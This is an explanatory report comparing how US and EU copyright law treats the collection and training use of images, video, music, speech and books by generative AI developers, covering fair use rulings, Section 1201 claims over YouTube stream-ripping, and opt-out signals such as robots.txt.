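# Consent and copyright in AI-generated images, video, audio and text: a comparison

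## How generators use existing works, and which rights protect each medium

Generative AI systems produce pictures, video, sound or writing in response to a typed request, or prompt. Developers build these systems by copying millions of existing works, mostly without asking the people who made them. Photographers, illustrators, film studios, YouTube creators, musicians, record labels, voice actors, novelists and newspapers have all sued over the practice, most of them in the United States. Their complaints are similar, but the rights behind them sometimes differ, because the law treats a song differently from a photograph and gives a speaking voice almost no copyright protection.

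A text-to-image system such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion turns a few words ("a lighthouse in fog, oil painting") into a picture. Text-to-video systems, like those of the company Runway, do the same for short clips. There are two kinds of text-to-audio system. Music generators such as Suno and Udio produce whole songs, often with vocals. Speech generators such as ElevenLabs read a script aloud, either in a stock voice or in an imitation of a particular person's. Text-to-text systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write prose, computer code and lyrics, and music publishers have objected to the lyrics.

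### From works to weights

Before training, the developer represents every work as numbers. A digital photograph is already a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. Video is a sequence of such grids, called frames, commonly 24 or 30 a second. Recorded sound is a list of measurements, 44,100 a second on a CD, so developers usually compress it into audio tokens, codes that each represent a very short stretch of sound. Text becomes word tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with its own number.

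A text model is then trained to predict the next token. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training program compares this prediction with what the author wrote. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so it is about 3.9 for a probability of 2% and about 0.7 for 50%. The program works out how each weight (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) contributed to the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and moves on to the next stretch of text. For a large model, the program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

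Most image generators learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to total static, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The penalty is the average squared difference between the estimated and actual noise. Once the model can do this at every noise level, it can start from pure static and remove noise step by step, guided by a prompt, until a new picture appears. Captions often include artists' names, which is why a name can work as an instruction. Video generators apply the method to a block of frames at once so that movement stays coherent. Music and speech generators either remove noise or predict the next audio token.

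Training produces a file of weights, which are billions of numbers in a large system. The system needs only that file to generate output, so the developer could delete the training works without affecting it. Whether the weights themselves hold copies of some works is disputed. Some products also fetch works when a user asks a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In August 2026, the instruction site wikiHow sued OpenAI over both training and retrieval, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026), a digest from a US group that represents copyright owners.

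### What the law protects

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images that someone fixed on paper, film or disk. It doesn't protect ideas, facts, methods or styles, so anyone can write a novel about a school for wizards or paint in dots. It is sometimes hard to tell whether something is protected. When the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence for copying the headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in court decisions) in its Westlaw service, the trial judge sent an appeal court the question of whether headnotes are original expression.

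For each medium the position in US law is roughly this:

| Work | What copyright covers | Usual owner | Other rights in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The image as taken: framing, light, timing | The photographer, or the employer of a staff photographer | The person pictured may control commercial use of their likeness |
| Film or video | Moving images and the sound that goes with them | The studio or production company; for an online video, usually its maker | Script and music often have separate owners |
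| Song (musical work) | Melody, harmony and lyrics | The songwriter, often with a music publisher | None beyond the copyright, as a rule |
| Sound recording | One captured performance of a song or text | The record label, or an independent artist | The song underneath it |
| Spoken performance | The recording and the script, but not the voice | Whoever commissioned the recording; the writer for the script | The speaker's right of publicity, where state law grants one |
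| Book | The text as written | The author, who licenses a publisher; academic authors often sign the copyright over | Illustrations may belong to someone else |

Music has the most layers of rights. According to the Copyright Alliance digest, Round Hill Music filed two suits on 17 August 2026. It sued Suno over both recordings and musical works, but sued Anthropic over musical works alone, presumably because a text model can use lyrics but not recordings. Each complaint included a sample list of 500 compositions.

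US law also limits the recording right to the actual captured sounds, so a new recording that merely imitates an old one does not infringe it, however close the imitation. The new recording may still infringe the copyright in the song. A label therefore has a stronger case against the copying of its recordings to train a music generator than against most of the generator's output. Speakers have even less protection, because copyright does not cover the voice itself.

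### Fair use and the European exception

No US statute deals specifically with AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. A judge weighs four factors, which Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets beside the early AI rulings:

1. The purpose and character of the use. It helps the developer if the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.
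2. The nature of the work. Novels, songs and paintings get more protection than factual writing, and unpublished works more than published ones.
3. The amount copied. Developers generally copy works whole, which tends to count against them. The US Copyright Office suggested in May 2025 that the factor could still favour a developer whose safeguards keep protected material out of the outputs.
4. The effect on the market for the original, including lost sales and lost licence fees.

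Judges have disagreed on how fair use applies to AI training. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence for using Westlaw headnotes to build a competing, non-generative legal research tool. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, calling the technology "spectacularly" transformative. Days later Judge Vincent Chhabria, also in California, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about books.

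Lawyers read the Meta ruling differently. Cleary Gottlieb groups it with Alsup's as a finding that training is transformative fair use. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises it as holding that training is usually not fair use, with Meta winning because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued their case badly. The decision has support for both readings. Chhabria thought that a flood of generated books might count as market harm, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of one. Alsup rejected the theory outright, so a plaintiff with sales data could plausibly win before Chhabria but lose before Alsup.

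Contreras's summary of fair-use rulings up to July 2026 contains only these three, all about text. They offer little direct guidance on a music generator whose songs might appear on the same streaming service as the originals.

A bigger test is under way in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a dozen or more combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers call this unlicensed copying that yields competing products. The US Department of Justice has filed in support of OpenAI, and Copyhype (2026), a copyright law blog, notes that 12 Democratic members of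 Congress have accused the department of doing so without consulting the Copyright Office.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows copying for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations, if the copier has lawful access to the work. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. Everyone else, including AI companies, may mine a work unless its owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, that reservation must be machine-readable.

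A European owner who does not opt out has, in effect, agreed to the copying. An American owner has no such opt-out, and neither the owner nor the developer knows whether the copying was lawful until a court rules. The European exception covers only copying for analysis, not an output that reproduces somebody's work. In November 2026, eleven EU countries, including Germany and Spain, called for the European Commission to propose stronger protection for the cultural sector.

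### Collecting, training, generating

A developer may act lawfully at one stage and unlawfully at another, so it matters which act a plaintiff complains about.

Collecting works is the first stage, and an owner can object to it even if the model never produces anything resembling the work. The owner may object to scraping (automated copying from websites), stream-ripping (saving a file from a service that is meant only to play it), or downloads from a shadow library (an online collection of pirated books). Alsup judged this stage separately from training. He approved Anthropic's training but refused to excuse its permanent library of pirated books, and the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, around $3,000 a book. Chhabria thought the pirated source made little difference.

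Many video creators have sued only over the collection of their videos. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated master chart of copyright DMCA and other claims in suits* (2026), from a website that tracks the litigation, lists suits against Runway, NVIDIA, Snap, Meta and ByteDance that allege that the companies broke technical locks but make no direct claim of copyright infringement. One likely reason is that the owner of a US work must register it before suing for infringement, which few people do for an online video, while courts have generally not required registration for a claim about locks.

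During training, the program copies each work again as it processes it. Plaintiffs often also claim that the developer removed copyright management information, such as the author's name, credit line or copyright notice. The Copyright Act of 1976 treats any physical object that holds a work as a copy, whatever technology was used, if people can perceive or reproduce the work from it, either directly or with a machine. So if someone can extract a song's lyrics from the finished model's weights, the publisher can argue that the weights are a copy.

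Copyhype argues more broadly that Congress deliberately wrote owners' rights in wide terms, to cover technology it could not foresee, and wrote the exceptions narrowly. That is a fair account of most of the Act, but the post expressly leaves out fair use, the open-ended exception on which the AI cases depend.

A complaint about generation needs an output that resembles a particular work or person closely enough to matter. Disney's suits against Midjourney and the Chinese company MiniMax centre on generated images and clips of its characters. Because customers usually type the prompts, the studios also claim that the companies are responsible for what their users do. The master chart lists no claim about digital locks or missing credits in these suits. Disney mainly objects to what the generators produce, whereas the YouTube creators, who also own video, mainly object to how companies obtained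 their material.

### How many suits, and over what

The most recent full count comes from ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, a map that showed 139 US suits on 31 August 2026. The map groups them by court and not by medium. Sorted by the kind of work the plaintiffs own, with combined cases counted separately, they divide approximately like this:

| Works in dispute | Suits (approximate) | Examples |
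|---|---|---|
| Text: books, news, reference works, code | 70 | *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, *Doe 1 v. GitHub* |
| Music: songs, lyrics, recordings | 20 | *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, *Concord v. Anthropic* |
| Film and video | 20 | *Disney v. Midjourney*, *Ted Entertainment v. NVIDIA* |
| Photographs and illustrations | 10 | *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, *Andersen v. Stability AI* |
| Speech | 3 | *Lehrman v. Lovo*, *Greene v. Google* |
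| Shareholder suits, and cases whose names do not reveal the work | 16 | *In re Adobe Stockholder Derivative Litigation* |

The cases don't sort neatly by medium. Five of the music suits are against Anthropic, whose product generates text, and a few cases on the map have a pirate library or a record label as the defendant. The larger number of text suits doesn't mean that writers have suffered most, because the same authors and publishers often sue several companies in turn. OpenAI alone faced 24 suits by June 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parallel litigation in 100-plus copyright suits v. AI companies produces litigation quagmire* (2026).

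The number of AI copyright lawsuits has grown fast, from 65 in early December 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of AI copyright lawsuits*. Music companies brought four of the six new suits that the Copyright Alliance recorded for August. One of them, by Gerencia 360 Music against Suno, dates from the same day as the map and is not on it. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight more in November, so the total was at least 148 by December.

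## How images, video, recordings and text are collected for training

Developers collect each medium by the easiest route. Most pictures on the web are on open pages, where anyone can save them. Recorded sound and video are largely on YouTube, which lets the public play files but tries to prevent downloads. The text of web pages is as open as the pictures, but most books in copyright aren't on the open web, so developers have bought paper copies or taken the books from shadow libraries. The route matters in US courts because a copyright owner who can prove that a developer bypassed copy protection or built a pirate collection may win even if the judge considers the training itself lawful.

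### Images: a list of links

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, is the best documented image collection, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained their model on parts of it. Each of its 5.85 billion entries pairs a picture's web address with a caption, so anyone training on it must download the pictures from the sites that host them.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built the list:

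1. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive whose operators have been copying web pages since 2008. Each monthly snapshot held around 3 billion pages.
2. They searched the code of those pages for image tags. A tag gives a picture's address, and many also carry alt-text, a short description that software can read aloud to blind visitors. They kept only pictures with alt-text, which became the captions.
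3. They downloaded the pictures, using about 300 small rented computers. Each computer got through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, a pace at which 50 billion links would take four to six months.
4. They threw out very small files, captions of fewer than five characters, and redundant or possibly malicious images.
5. They compared each remaining picture with its caption using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. English pairs needed at least 0.28 and other pairs 0.26. About 90% of some 50 billion pictures failed.
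6. They published the address, caption, dimensions and score of each surviving pair, with estimates of whether the picture was pornographic and whether it bore a watermark.

LAION downloaded each picture once to check it against its caption, and the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued over that download. A developer who wants to train on a picture has to download it again from its link, which fails if the photographer has taken the picture down.

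A watermark often means that somebody is selling the picture. LAION scored the pictures in its LAION-5B list for watermarks but let users decide whether to exclude the marked ones. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the list only for academic research. Their paper presents Stable Diffusion as evidence of the list's usefulness.

Unlike most other owners, photographers can search the list for their own work. Finding a picture there shows that a developer could have downloaded it, but not that a particular developer did.

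### Video and sound: downloads from YouTube

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced the sources of 3,916 public datasets, of which 95 were speech and 104 video. YouTube supplied 71% of the video and 69% of the speech. Until about 2017, speech researchers relied mainly on telephone calls, audiobooks and recruited speakers, but internet video has since overtaken all of these.

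The audit did not cover images or music. Its speech datasets were mostly made for speech recognition, which turns speech into text, although developers can reuse them to train speech generators. It also covered only public datasets, and companies' private datasets usually become known only through lawsuits or leaks.

YouTube's terms of service forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos whose makers have chosen a permissive licence. The terms also license Google, YouTube's owner, to use uploads for the service's "business", which Longpre and colleagues think may include building AI models. Google may therefore have permission to build AI models from uploads, a practice its competitors are now defending in court.

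A developer can easily miss these restrictions, because the people who assemble a dataset attach their own licence. Only about a third of the speech and video datasets had a non-commercial licence, but when Longpre and colleagues traced the material to its sources, they found non-commercial restrictions on 78% of the speech hours and 99% of the video hours. Academic organisations accounted for 71% of the video releases and 47% of the speech releases, so companies that train on public datasets often use collections that university researchers assembled.

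Downloading a video from YouTube takes more steps than saving a picture. When someone presses play, YouTube sends the browser a list of addresses for the video's files, usually with separate files for sound and picture. For many videos, the address contains a scrambled code, and YouTube's servers don't release the file properly until they receive the unscrambled version. The player, a program that runs in the browser, unscrambles the code in a few steps, such as reversing the characters and swapping some of them. YouTube keeps changing these steps, which is why lawyers and programmers call the system a "rolling cipher".

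YT-DLP, a free program maintained by volunteers, replaces the player in this exchange. It downloads the player's code, works out the current series of operations, applies it, requests the file and saves it to disk. Users can choose to download only the sound, and can give the program a list of thousands of addresses to process unattended. YT-DLP succeeded an older program, YT-DL, and both appear repeatedly in the music cases.

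### Why breaking the cipher is a separate claim

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, deals with locks. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026), a law firm's case note, explains the distinction on which the YouTube cases depend. An access control keeps people from reaching a work without permission, as a password does. A copy control lets them reach the work but keeps them from duplicating it. The statute treats the two differently:

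| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating the lock yourself | Unlawful | Not unlawful under section 1201 |
| Supplying tools to defeat it | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The gap in the table leaves room for people with lawful access to a work to make fair use of it. In his order in the Suno case, Judge Dennis Saylor describes the act as balancing this public interest in fair use against the owner's interest in restricting access (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, 2026).

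AI companies argue that YouTube's rolling cipher controls only copying, not access, because anyone can watch a YouTube video free of charge without an account. The record labels answer that permission to watch a stream is not permission to access the underlying file. They rely on older rulings about DVDs, which held that the encryption restricting playback to licensed players was an access control, even though buyers were allowed to watch the film.

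In April 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York provisionally accepted the DVD comparison in the labels' suit against Udio. Udio argued that YouTube's cipher works differently from DVD encryption. Hellerstein replied that the labels' complaint did not describe the technology in enough detail to settle this, and that Udio could raise the argument again once there was evidence. A licensed DVD player and the YouTube player do much the same job, although a DVD buyer, unlike a YouTube viewer, has paid for access.

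Other judges have also allowed the theory to proceed. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes a report on a Californian dispute between YouTubers over clips in a reaction video, in which a magistrate judge held that the plaintiff had adequately alleged that the cipher is an access control. In 2022, a Connecticut judge ruled against Yout, a stream-ripping site that wanted a declaration that its service was legal, and Yout appealed. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) reports that the site and the record industry's trade body were still arguing in November 2025 about whether a freely watchable video has any access restriction at all. The appeal is before the Second Circuit, which includes New York, so its decision would bind Hellerstein too.

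Ordinary web scraping usually doesn't involve bypassing a digital lock. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and PCMag, sued OpenAI under section 1201 for ignoring its robots.txt file, which lists the pages a site asks crawlers not to visit. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reproduces his reasoning that the file's instructions are "merely requests", which a crawler gets past just by disregarding them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Stein also dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment because federal copyright law displaces it.

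Scraping may be unlawful if a site checks for bots and the scraper disguises itself. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises a ruling on Reddit's claims against SerpApi, whose software extracts Google's search results, and its customer Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit alleged that the software used proxies and false browser identities to get past Google's anti-bot system, SearchGuard, and the judge let the claims proceed against both companies. Google also sued over the scraping of its results, but a judge dismissed that suit in July 2026 and left Google free to refile, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

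Owners like section 1201 because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but may not be a defence to bypassing a technical lock. Appeal courts disagree about whether the owner must also show a connection between the bypassing and an infringement. The appeal court for California has ruled that the owner need not. The judge in the Reddit case avoided the question by finding a connection. If other courts do require one, a developer whose training is fair use would have a good argument that the section 1201 claim fails too. An owner who wins can collect between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, in addition to any damages for infringement.

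### What Suno has admitted

Suno has made the fullest admissions about collection. In its first answer to the major labels' lawsuit, in August 2024, it said that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, but named no source. In May 2025 it told the labels privately that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools. The labels then asked to add a section 1201 claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025), Suno objected that the labels were confusing access to songs with copying. It also argued that their real aim was to get around its fair use defence.

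Saylor allowed the claim on 18 August 2026. In its formal answer of 1 September, Suno admitted using YT-DLP to obtain YouTube audio for training and said it had shown its model tens of millions of recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Suno's new terms of service, published in August, prohibit customers from stream-ripping the songs they generate.

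There are now two suits against Suno. The first, from June 2024, concerns 560 recordings, which the labels say were only examples because Suno would not tell them what it had used. After the labels got access to the training data, they asked to add 61,026 more. Saylor refused and suggested a separate case. The second suit, filed on 18 September, covers 60,202 recordings and includes its own section 1201 claim (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026).

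Suno answered that complaint on 20 October. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno again admitted that its training audio included YouTube recordings it had obtained with YT-DLP, but did not admit breaking the law. It denied the labels' account of what YouTube meant the cipher to do, pleaded fair use, and argued that the labels have no standing to sue over the circumvention. The standing argument might be its best on the facts, because the cipher belongs to YouTube, which isn't a plaintiff.

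In the first case, the labels want up to $150,000 a recording, or $84 million at most. At the same rate, damages in the second suit would reach about $9 billion if a court counted each recording as a separate work. Suno pleads that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce damages to $200 a work.

On 30 October Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the record labels' second case against it until he has ruled on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) also reports that the parties in the first case now have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide it. An American ruling on whether Suno collected recordings lawfully is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. In Germany, the court in *GEMA v. Suno* has already found that, because Suno ripped recordings from streams, it lacked the lawful access that the European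 exception requires.

### The YouTube creators

Video makers rely on the same theory with less evidence. Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, and the golf channels MrShortGame Golf and Golfholics have filed proposed class actions, meaning suits on behalf of everyone in a similar position, first against NVIDIA in November 2025 and then against Meta, Snap and ByteDance. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) notes that in the NVIDIA suit they cited leaked messages that the news site 404 Media had published under a headline about the company scraping "a human lifetime" of videos per day.

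In April 2026, YouTube creators also sued Amazon, OpenAI and Apple. Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* describes the three complaints as nearly identical and says they target Amazon's Nova Reel, OpenAI's Sora and Apple's video models. An earlier YouTube plaintiff, David Millette, sued OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows that he withdrew the suits against Google and NVIDIA.

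The early complaints against ByteDance described YouTube's protections in general terms, and ByteDance argued that the creators had described only a copy control. The creators rewrote their complaint, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video creator Ted Entertainment now alleges YouTube videos have not just 1* (2026) reports that the new version lists five protective measures. In October Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California let the rewritten complaint go ahead, finding it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had got around at least some of the protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

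Snap, Apple and Runway have also failed to get similar suits dismissed. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports a ruling against Snap on 19 August, and its *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports one against Apple on 9 October. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that a New York judge has refused to dismiss a class action against Runway.

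At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so none of these rulings establishes that the cipher is an access control or that anyone defeated it. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon, in its motion to dismiss, argues that the creators have not linked it to particular datasets, which makes their case "entirely speculative". The labels do not have this problem with Suno, which has admitted where it got its audio. Meta makes the copy-control argument and disputes the creators' standing in its own motion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta seeks dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA case based on YouTube videos* (2026).

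### Text: crawls, scanned books and shadow libraries

Most of a language model's training text comes from the web, often from the same Common Crawl archive that LAION used. The archive stores the text of each page, so a developer can download billions of pages without visiting the original sites. The developer then removes menus and advertisements, deletes duplicates and discards pages that look like spam. OpenAI reported in 2020 that filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60% of the training mix for its GPT-3 model, and two collections of books made up another 16%.

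Longpre and colleagues' figures for text cover post-training datasets, the smaller collections used after a language model's main training to teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Encyclopaedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied roughly half of the 2.1 trillion tokens. Text written by other AI models was growing fastest. Almost all the tokens (99.8%) came from sources with some non-commercial restriction, often because OpenAI and other developers forbid people to use their models' output to build competing models. The figures don't show how many books a company used in the earlier and much larger stage of training, which is what book authors' lawsuits are about.

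Books are valuable to developers because they are long, edited and varied. The law on how to obtain them comes largely from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that the writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed in 2024. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, including at least five million from the shadow library Library Genesis. It kept them in a central library and never used some of them for training. From 2024 it also spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Scanning also avoids section 1201, because printed books have no digital locks, while e-books sold in shops usually do.

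Judge Alsup's ruling dealt with three kinds of copying:

- Training on the books was fair use. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use as well. Each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and had destroyed, and the company did not share the files outside.
- Keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Alsup saw the building of a permanent, general-purpose collection as a use in its own right, and one that displaced sales copy for copy. Buying a title later would not undo the earlier piracy, though it might reduce the damages.

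In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup did not have to decide what happens if a developer downloads a pirated book, trains on it and immediately deletes it, but he doubted that any company could justify taking from a pirate site what it could have bought. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria instead treated the download as a step towards training and judged it by that purpose. He left open a claim that Meta had also distributed books through BitTorrent software, which normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. Anthropic settled *Bartz* before an appeal court could choose between the two approaches.

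### Why the route has mattered most for books and music

| Medium | Usual source | Obstacle | Main US dispute over collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Open web pages, found through a crawl | Requests such as robots.txt | Ordinary infringement claims |
| Video | YouTube | Rolling cipher and other measures | Section 1201 suits by YouTube creators |
| Music | YouTube | Rolling cipher | Section 1201 claims against Suno and Udio |
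| Speech | YouTube; formerly phone calls, audiobooks and volunteers | Rolling cipher, for YouTube audio | Little so far, as speakers sue mainly over their voices |
| Web text | Crawls | Requests, sometimes bot checks | Section 1201 claim over robots.txt, which failed |
| Books | Printed copies; shadow libraries | Price | Anthropic's pirated library |

In the United States, record labels and novelists can object to how their work was obtained as well as to the copying itself. A label can object to the broken cipher, and a novelist to Anthropic's pirated library. A photographer can object only to the copying, and then has to face the fair use defence, because websites send picture files to anyone who requests them and a browser has to download a file to display it. The amount of copying doesn't explain this difference, since LAION processed about 50 billion pictures, some seven thousand times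 the number of books in Anthropic's pirated library.

Whether a work is for sale also matters. Alsup's reasoning about the library depended on the fact that Anthropic could have bought the books. Most pictures on the web are not for sale, so their owners have no lost sale to point to. Stock agencies such as Getty Images do sell their pictures, so their position is stronger than that of someone who posts holiday photographs.

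Publishers and labels are also better prepared to sue. They routinely register their works with the US Copyright Office, and early registration entitles an owner to the large fixed damages that make a case worth bringing. They can match their catalogues against a developer's files, as the labels did with Suno's. Few photographers register more than a fraction of their pictures. Few YouTube creators register much of their work either, but they can sue developers for bypassing YouTube's technical protections against downloading.

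If image sites put their files behind a bot check and other judges follow the Reddit ruling, a scraper that disguised itself to get past the check could also face a section 1201 claim.

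## Opting out: what refusing consent means in each medium

Few copyright owners learn of a download in time to stop it, so the main way to refuse consent is to announce the refusal in advance. In the European Union, such an announcement can make commercial copying unlawful. It has less force in the United States, where Ziff Davis lost its claim that ignoring such an announcement amounts to breaking a digital lock.

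### Notice, opt-out, opt-in and informed consent

People on both sides often mean different things by "consent", and some of these meanings require far more of a developer than others.

- Notice means telling owners that a developer has used their works or is about to. The developer would have to publish what it collected in a form that owners can search. Notice alone gives nobody the power to refuse.
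- Under an opt-out rule, a developer may use a work unless its owner has objected. It has to look for objections before copying, and look again each time it collects.
- Under an opt-in rule, it may use a work only after the owner agrees, so it has to find the owner first, or several owners for most recorded songs.
- Informed consent, a standard from medical research, is an opt-in by someone who understands what they are agreeing to. The developer would have to explain what the model is for, who may use it and for how long, and what happens if the owner has second thoughts. The last is the hardest, because deleting a work from a dataset does not remove what a finished model has learned from it.

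An opt-out without notice is weak, since people rarely object to copying they don't know about.

### How a website refuses

The oldest opt-out signal, robots.txt, is a text file at a fixed address on a website. It dates from 1994, when site owners wanted to keep troublesome search crawlers away from some of their pages.

1. Before fetching anything else, a well-behaved crawler requests the file, for example from example.com/robots.txt.
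2. It looks for the block of lines headed with its own name. OpenAI's training crawler goes by GPTBot, for instance, and Common Crawl's by CCBot. If no block names the crawler, it follows the block for all crawlers, if there is one.
3. It compares each page's address with the "Disallow" and "Allow" lines in that block. If two lines conflict, the longer and more specific one wins.
4. It fetches the permitted pages and skips the others, though nothing forces it to.

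Site owners have had to block each company's crawler by name, so their lists miss new crawlers. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed an alternative in which the owner writes an ordinary robots.txt block but puts a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, in place of the crawler's name (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months", and Anthropic has begun work without giving a date. Meta has not committed to it, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

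The proposal is a draft by one Anthropic engineer and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) says that adoption by four such large companies may still make it the standard in practice. The proposal covers only training, not the use of a page to answer someone's question, although Google will also apply it to Gemini answers that draw on web pages. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, told reporters it was "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl.

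The IETF has its own working group, AI Preferences. Its September draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), defines three uses: training a generative model, feeding a work to a model that is answering a question, and search. An owner can allow or disallow each one, and if two statements conflict, the stricter applies. If the owner has not expressed a preference, it counts as "unknown". The draft does not specify how developers should treat an unknown, which is where opt-out and opt-in differ. Under the draft, recipients can also decide whether to follow a preference. The group's deadline slipped from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, and the September draft still carries a warning that it does not reflect consensus.

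Publishers who would rather be paid than refuse consent can use Really Simple Licensing (RSL), whose backers released version 1.0 in December 2025. A line in robots.txt directs crawlers to a licence file, which can permit training if the developer pays. Press Gazette counted about 1,500 media organisations that endorse RSL, but endorsing it is free, and the scheme works only if AI companies read the file.

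| Signal | Where the owner puts it | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One file for the whole site | Crawlers, by name | In general use |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | A file, a page's code, or a header sent with each file | Text and data mining, as the EU directive defines it | Available but rare |
| Content Signals, from the network company Cloudflare | A line in robots.txt | Training, AI answers, search | In use since 2025 |
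| Shared training token | A block in robots.txt | Training | Companies start in 2027 |
| IETF AI Preferences | A line in robots.txt or a header | Training, AI answers, search | Draft |
| RSL 1.0 | A licence file linked from robots.txt | The same uses, with payment terms | Final |

With a registry, owners list their works in one place, and developers check the list before training. Have I Been Trained, which the start-up Spawning launched in 2022, lets people search the LAION-5B list and mark their own pictures as off limits. That December, Stability AI promised to leave marked pictures out of Stable Diffusion 3. The promise was voluntary, and no other developer had to consult the registry. Its entries are web addresses, as LAION's are, so a photographer with five copies of a picture online would have to find and mark all five.

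### Kneschke v. LAION

Judges disagree about what counts as a valid reservation of rights under European law. The leading case is Robert Kneschke's suit over a photograph that LAION downloaded from a stock agency's website in 2021. The agency's terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated downloading and scraping.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 because it classed LAION as a research organisation, and the research exception allows no opt-out. The judges also remarked, more importantly for everyone else, that a prohibition in plain language might well count as machine-readable, since AI systems can now read it. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) objected that the court had not considered what software could do in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

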